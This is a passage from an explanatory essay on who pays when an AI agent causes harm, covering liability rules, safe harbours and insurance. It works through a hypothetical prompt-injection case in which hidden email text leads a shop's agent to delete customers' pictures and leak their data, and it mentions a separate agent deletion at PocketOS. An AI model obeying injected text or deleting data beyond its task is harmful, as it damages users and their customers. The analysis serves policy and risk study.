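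| Approving deletions and bulk messages | Shop, if the vendor has built the step | It knows which actions to expect |
| Keeping backups | Shop, or the vendor if it stores the files | The shop knows which files are irreplaceable |

The vendor can do the work once for all its clients. If a feature that holds bulk messages for approval costs €200,000 to build and the vendor has 10,000 clients, it costs €20 per client. A photo shop could not build the feature at a sensible price. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) uses Calabresi's idea to explain why many scholars favour strict liability for companies that provide agents. Users are badly placed to spot a defect, and those who find one may be unable to change how the agent works.

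Suppose each client has a 1% chance a year of an attack like the photo shop's. Keeping deleted files recoverable would avoid €60,000 of the loss, an expected saving of €600 per client each year. Holding bulk messages would avoid the €120,000 that followed from the leak, an expected saving of €1,200. How much of this the vendor itself would save, and so how much reason it has to build these features, depends on the rules on who pays.

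| Rules | Vendor's yearly saving per client from recoverable deletions | From holding bulk messages |
|---|---|---|
| Cap holds | €0 | €0 |
| Duty of care to customers | €300 | €400 |
| EU rules | €300 | €0 |
| Gross negligence, no reduction | €600 | €1,200 |

When the cap holds, the vendor saves nothing from either feature, because the remaining losses still exceed €6,000. Even stopping every attack would save it only €60 per client. The EU rules give the vendor a reason to prevent deletions, but not leaks unless it is also liable under data protection law. Liability for gross negligence gives the vendor an incentive equal to the full value of both features, but the vendor can avoid that liability by taking slight care, so it mostly discourages extreme conduct.

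A common reply is that the shop and the vendor can settle this between themselves. Gabison and Xian trace it to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement whoever is initially liable. Providers cannot foresee every use of their agents and do not want unlimited exposure, so on this view contracts should allocate the risk once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable by default. The photo shop bears nearly the whole loss when the cap is enforced, so it should gladly pay an extra €20 a year for an agent that holds bulk messages.

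This works only if the shop can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Vendors all describe their agents as secure, and a shopkeeper cannot run thousands of test attacks. The customers take no part in the bargain. Vendors still have some reason to be careful because they want to protect their reputations, and Bankr reimbursed its users without a court order. But a weakness that stays hidden until an attack does little harm to a vendor's reputation before then.

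### How carefully, and how much

Liability also affects how much people use an agent. Steven Shavell analysed this effect in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A careful driver still causes some accidents. Under negligence, the driver owes nothing for them, so has no legal reason to drive less. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident and will make a trip only if it is worth more than the risk it creates for others.

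Suppose the photo shop could save €500 a year by letting its agent answer questions about old orders. Even with every sensible precaution, this would add a 1% yearly chance that customers lose €70,000 between them, an expected loss of €700 a year. Under negligence, the shop would go ahead, because it has been careful and would owe nothing. It would not do so under strict liability, because it would have to cover those losses, and the expected €700 exceeds the €500 saving. A court could in theory call the extra use careless, but courts are much better at judging whether someone ran an agent properly than whether they ran it too much.

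Agents make this problem worse than it is for human clerks. A shop that wants a clerk to read twice as much mail has to pay for the extra hours, which limits the risk, but an agent can read the extra mail for a few euros.

If the vendor were strictly liable to its clients' customers, it would add the cost, about €700 a year, to each client's €6,000 fee, and a shop that valued the agent at only €6,300 would stop using it. A flat increase would also penalise cautious shops, so the vendor would do better to charge more for risky permissions, such as sending bulk mail overnight.

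Strict liability also has a drawback, because victims who are sure of full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. This matters little for the shop's customers, who can do little except keep copies of their pictures, but it matters a great deal for the shop. If the vendor had to cover all the shop's losses, the shop could connect every folder to the agent and skip its backups. Lawmakers usually reduce compensation for a claimant's own fault, which gives the shop a reason to take care but not to use the agent less. Shavell found that no liability rule leads both sides to choose the right amount of care and the right amount of activity.

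On this reasoning, strict liability suits the customers' claims against the companies, and fault suits the shop's claim against the vendor. But strict liability works only if the company can pay. A company with few assets has too little reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay, as Shavell showed in later work on "judgment-proof" defendants. A start-up with €1 million in the bank treats a €700 million loss across its clients much like a €1 million one.

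### Strict liability, fault or a shared plan?

Legal scholars who favour strict liability often argue that nobody can trace what went wrong inside an AI system. David Vladeck wrote in 2014 that autonomous machines might act without any human principal to blame, which would make strict liability the only stable answer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise treats liability without proof of fault, like that for manufacturing defects, as a workable option for AI. The argument about tracing is weaker for injected content than for most AI failures, because the log will often show which email changed the agent's behaviour. Shavell's argument fits better, because attacks will get through even when everyone has been careful, and under negligence the people with the least control then pay for them.

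In a negligence claim, *Operational Agency* (2026) would count the cost of filters, guardrails and human oversight as the burden in the Hand formula, so a vendor that left out a cheap safeguard would lose. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. A vendor with test results and control over the design is better placed than a photo shop to do both, unless the vendor is a small start-up.

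Kolt also sees a danger in applying the law of human agents too literally to AI. An employer's liability depends partly on its control over the worker, so a business might escape liability by not controlling its AI agent. And if courts hold specialised agents to a higher standard, large AI companies may leave those products to smaller firms that build them less safely.

Shapira and colleagues also mention an idea from legal scholars to make companies give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. The amount could hardly exceed the €6,000 fee for one photo shop, but across 10,000 clients it could reach €60 million. That might change what a vendor builds, though the money would not necessarily match the victims' losses.

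Yao takes a different approach, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together. Yao would have courts examine the harmful step in the agent's log and ask four questions:

- Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of ordinary steps connect that goal to the harm?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible act or one that affects outsiders, without confirmation?

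The shop had told its agent to handle the mail. That task did not require emptying a folder of customers' pictures, so the deletion served a new goal that no one at the shop had approved. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons the job to pursue private business, in which case the employer is not liable. The shop would therefore not be liable for the deletion, and the company that built the agent would be strictly liable for a design that let it depart from the plan unchecked.

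An attacker could change this result by wording the hidden text differently. If it looked like a customer's request to remove old pictures, deleting them would be an ordinary step in handling mail. Yao would then treat the agent like an independent contractor, whose client sets the goal but not the method. The vendor might still be liable, but for omitting a confirmation step, and the shop could share the blame if it had knowingly given the agent broad discretion. It would be odd if the attacker's phrasing decided whether the vendor was strictly liable.

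Kolt's objection also applies to the contractor comparison, since a shop that gives vague instructions and never checks the results has the least control. Yao answers that knowingly granting blanket authority can count as the user's own carelessness. By that standard, a company that deliberately switched off approvals would be careless, but a shopkeeper who accepted the default settings might not be.

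Yao proposes holding companies that build agents to a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent would ask the user to confirm high-risk actions, disclose how reliable its information is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter. A court could verify these features without judging the model's inner workings. Poor logs would count against the company that controlled them, so a vendor would not gain an advantage by recording little. Yao concedes that the framework has not been tested against court decisions and that users may get used to clicking through confirmations.

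### Does following a standard protect a company?

A shop that cannot judge an agent itself could rely on a certificate, and some lawmakers shield companies from liability if they meet a recognised standard, an arrangement called a safe harbour. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence to negligence and similar claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The defence could help a photo shop in Ohio with claims over leaked records but not deleted pictures, because the statute concerns unauthorised access to personal information. Since September 2025, Texas has protected smaller businesses from punitive damages on similar terms. Its requirements for businesses with fewer than 20 employees include password policies and staff training, neither of which would stop an injected email.

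The main objection to safe harbours is that a poor or outdated standard would protect companies without protecting anyone else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that legislators could lock in a premature standard that companies can easily game. It describes a compromise in which governments license private bodies to audit AI products and can revoke the licences. If a product passed, courts would presume that its maker had taken reasonable care, though a claimant could probably rebut this.

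Without such a law, certification rarely decides a negligence case in the United States, but the documents it produces help defendants show what they did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats a company's governance framework as evidence of care. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because courts have preferred free public guidance in cybersecurity cases.

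A certificate is of little use to a shop if the auditor checked only that the agent has safeguards against hostile text, and not how many test attacks get past them. Of the four main AI standards that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores in regular tests. Three of the paper's contributors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns that standard and insures agents. They disclose this and list the standard's drawbacks, including its cost to companies and its constantly changing requirements.

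A safe harbour also shifts part of the loss away from the vendor. If a certified vendor owed the photo shop's customers nothing, its share would fall from as much as €76,000 to €6,000, and the shop or its customers would bear the difference. That might be fair if the standard prevented most attacks, but it would be bad for the victims if the standard prevented few.

### Which insurance policy pays?

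Insurance can make a loss bearable, and an insurer can demand precautions that a small business would not think of. Suppose only the photo shop is liable to its customers, so it loses €300,000 before the vendor pays anything. If the shop has cyber insurance with a €10,000 excess, the insurer would pay €290,000 and could recover at most €6,000 from the vendor. The insurer would then have a strong reason to require backups and limits on bulk mail before selling the next policy.

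For years most business policies did not mention AI, so a loss involving it might fall under whichever policy fitted the facts. Insurers call this "silent AI". Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that Trout and colleagues estimate more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may come from such policies. Lyons (2026) recalls in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers had the same problem with hacking losses twenty years ago and responded with exclusions and specialised cyber policies. They are now doing the same for AI, but more quickly.

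In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard American policy wording, released optional exclusions for commercial general liability (CGL) policies. These policies cover businesses that injure people or damage property. The broadest form removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any trained system that can create content or responses. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. By April, insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions.

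An agent built on a language model plainly meets the definition. An insurer would argue that the photo shop's whole loss arose out of generative AI, and the shop would answer that it arose out of a crime. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they tend to resolve doubts about an exclusion in the customer's favour.

For leaked and deleted data, the new AI exclusions probably remove less coverage than they seem to. The standard general liability form already excluded most claims for lost electronic data, and many insurers had added an exclusion for leaked personal information. The AI exclusions matter more when a leak leads to physical harm, as when a stalker uses a leaked address.

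The photo shop would depend mainly on its cyber policy to recover the loss, but the policy's wording may not cover what happened. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that such policies often cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and it is uncertain whether prompt injection qualifies. The attacker only sent an email to an address meant to receive email, and the agent that opened the files had permission to open them. The shop would reply that nobody authorised the attacker to use the agent. The insurer Chubb tells brokers to ask whether a client's cyber policy covers prompt injection, which suggests that buyers should not assume it does. A deletion like the one at PocketOS could be even harder to fit within the policy's wording, because no attacker was involved.

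The vendor would turn to errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses that a company's professional mistakes cause to others. Some of its exclusions are very broad. Leung and colleagues matched 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that one exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley, for professional and directors' liability, applied to 39 of the threats. Where they could identify a position, 53% of the pairings between a threat and a product or exclusion offered cover, 27% were unclear and 20% excluded it. They relied largely on insurers' public descriptions, and treat 53% as an upper limit because the contracts may cover less.

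There is also a smaller market for insurance written for AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover to companies whose agents pass its audit, and the insurer Armilla offers up to $25 million. AIUC's policies could cover, for example, an AI sales agent that exposes customers' personal details, and their price depends on how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). A liability cap takes away a vendor's reason to build better controls, and such pricing could restore it. If holding bulk messages cut the premium by more than €20 per client, the vendor would build the feature even though it owed the shop only €6,000.

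Insurers are cautious about injection for two reasons. First, an agent that can read private data, take in outside text and send messages is exposed by design. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the photo shop's agent has all three abilities. Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covers or excludes this combination, and conclude that companies should remove one of the abilities or add controls before looking for insurance. Second, the same attack could hit many clients at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at model providers. A vendor with a specialised policy might therefore not be paid if the insurer blames the model for following the instructions in the email.

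Small businesses are the most likely to have no cover. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for them in March 2026, but Rosanes (2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*) reported in August that no "admitted" product, meaning one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state, replaced the excluded cover. Many firms do not know they have a gap. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, thinks insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

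The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some of the harms. Compulsory insurance would help when the party that owes the money cannot pay. An uninsured photo shop facing a €294,000 loss might close, and its customers would then collect little of their €70,000 unless the vendor owed them money directly.
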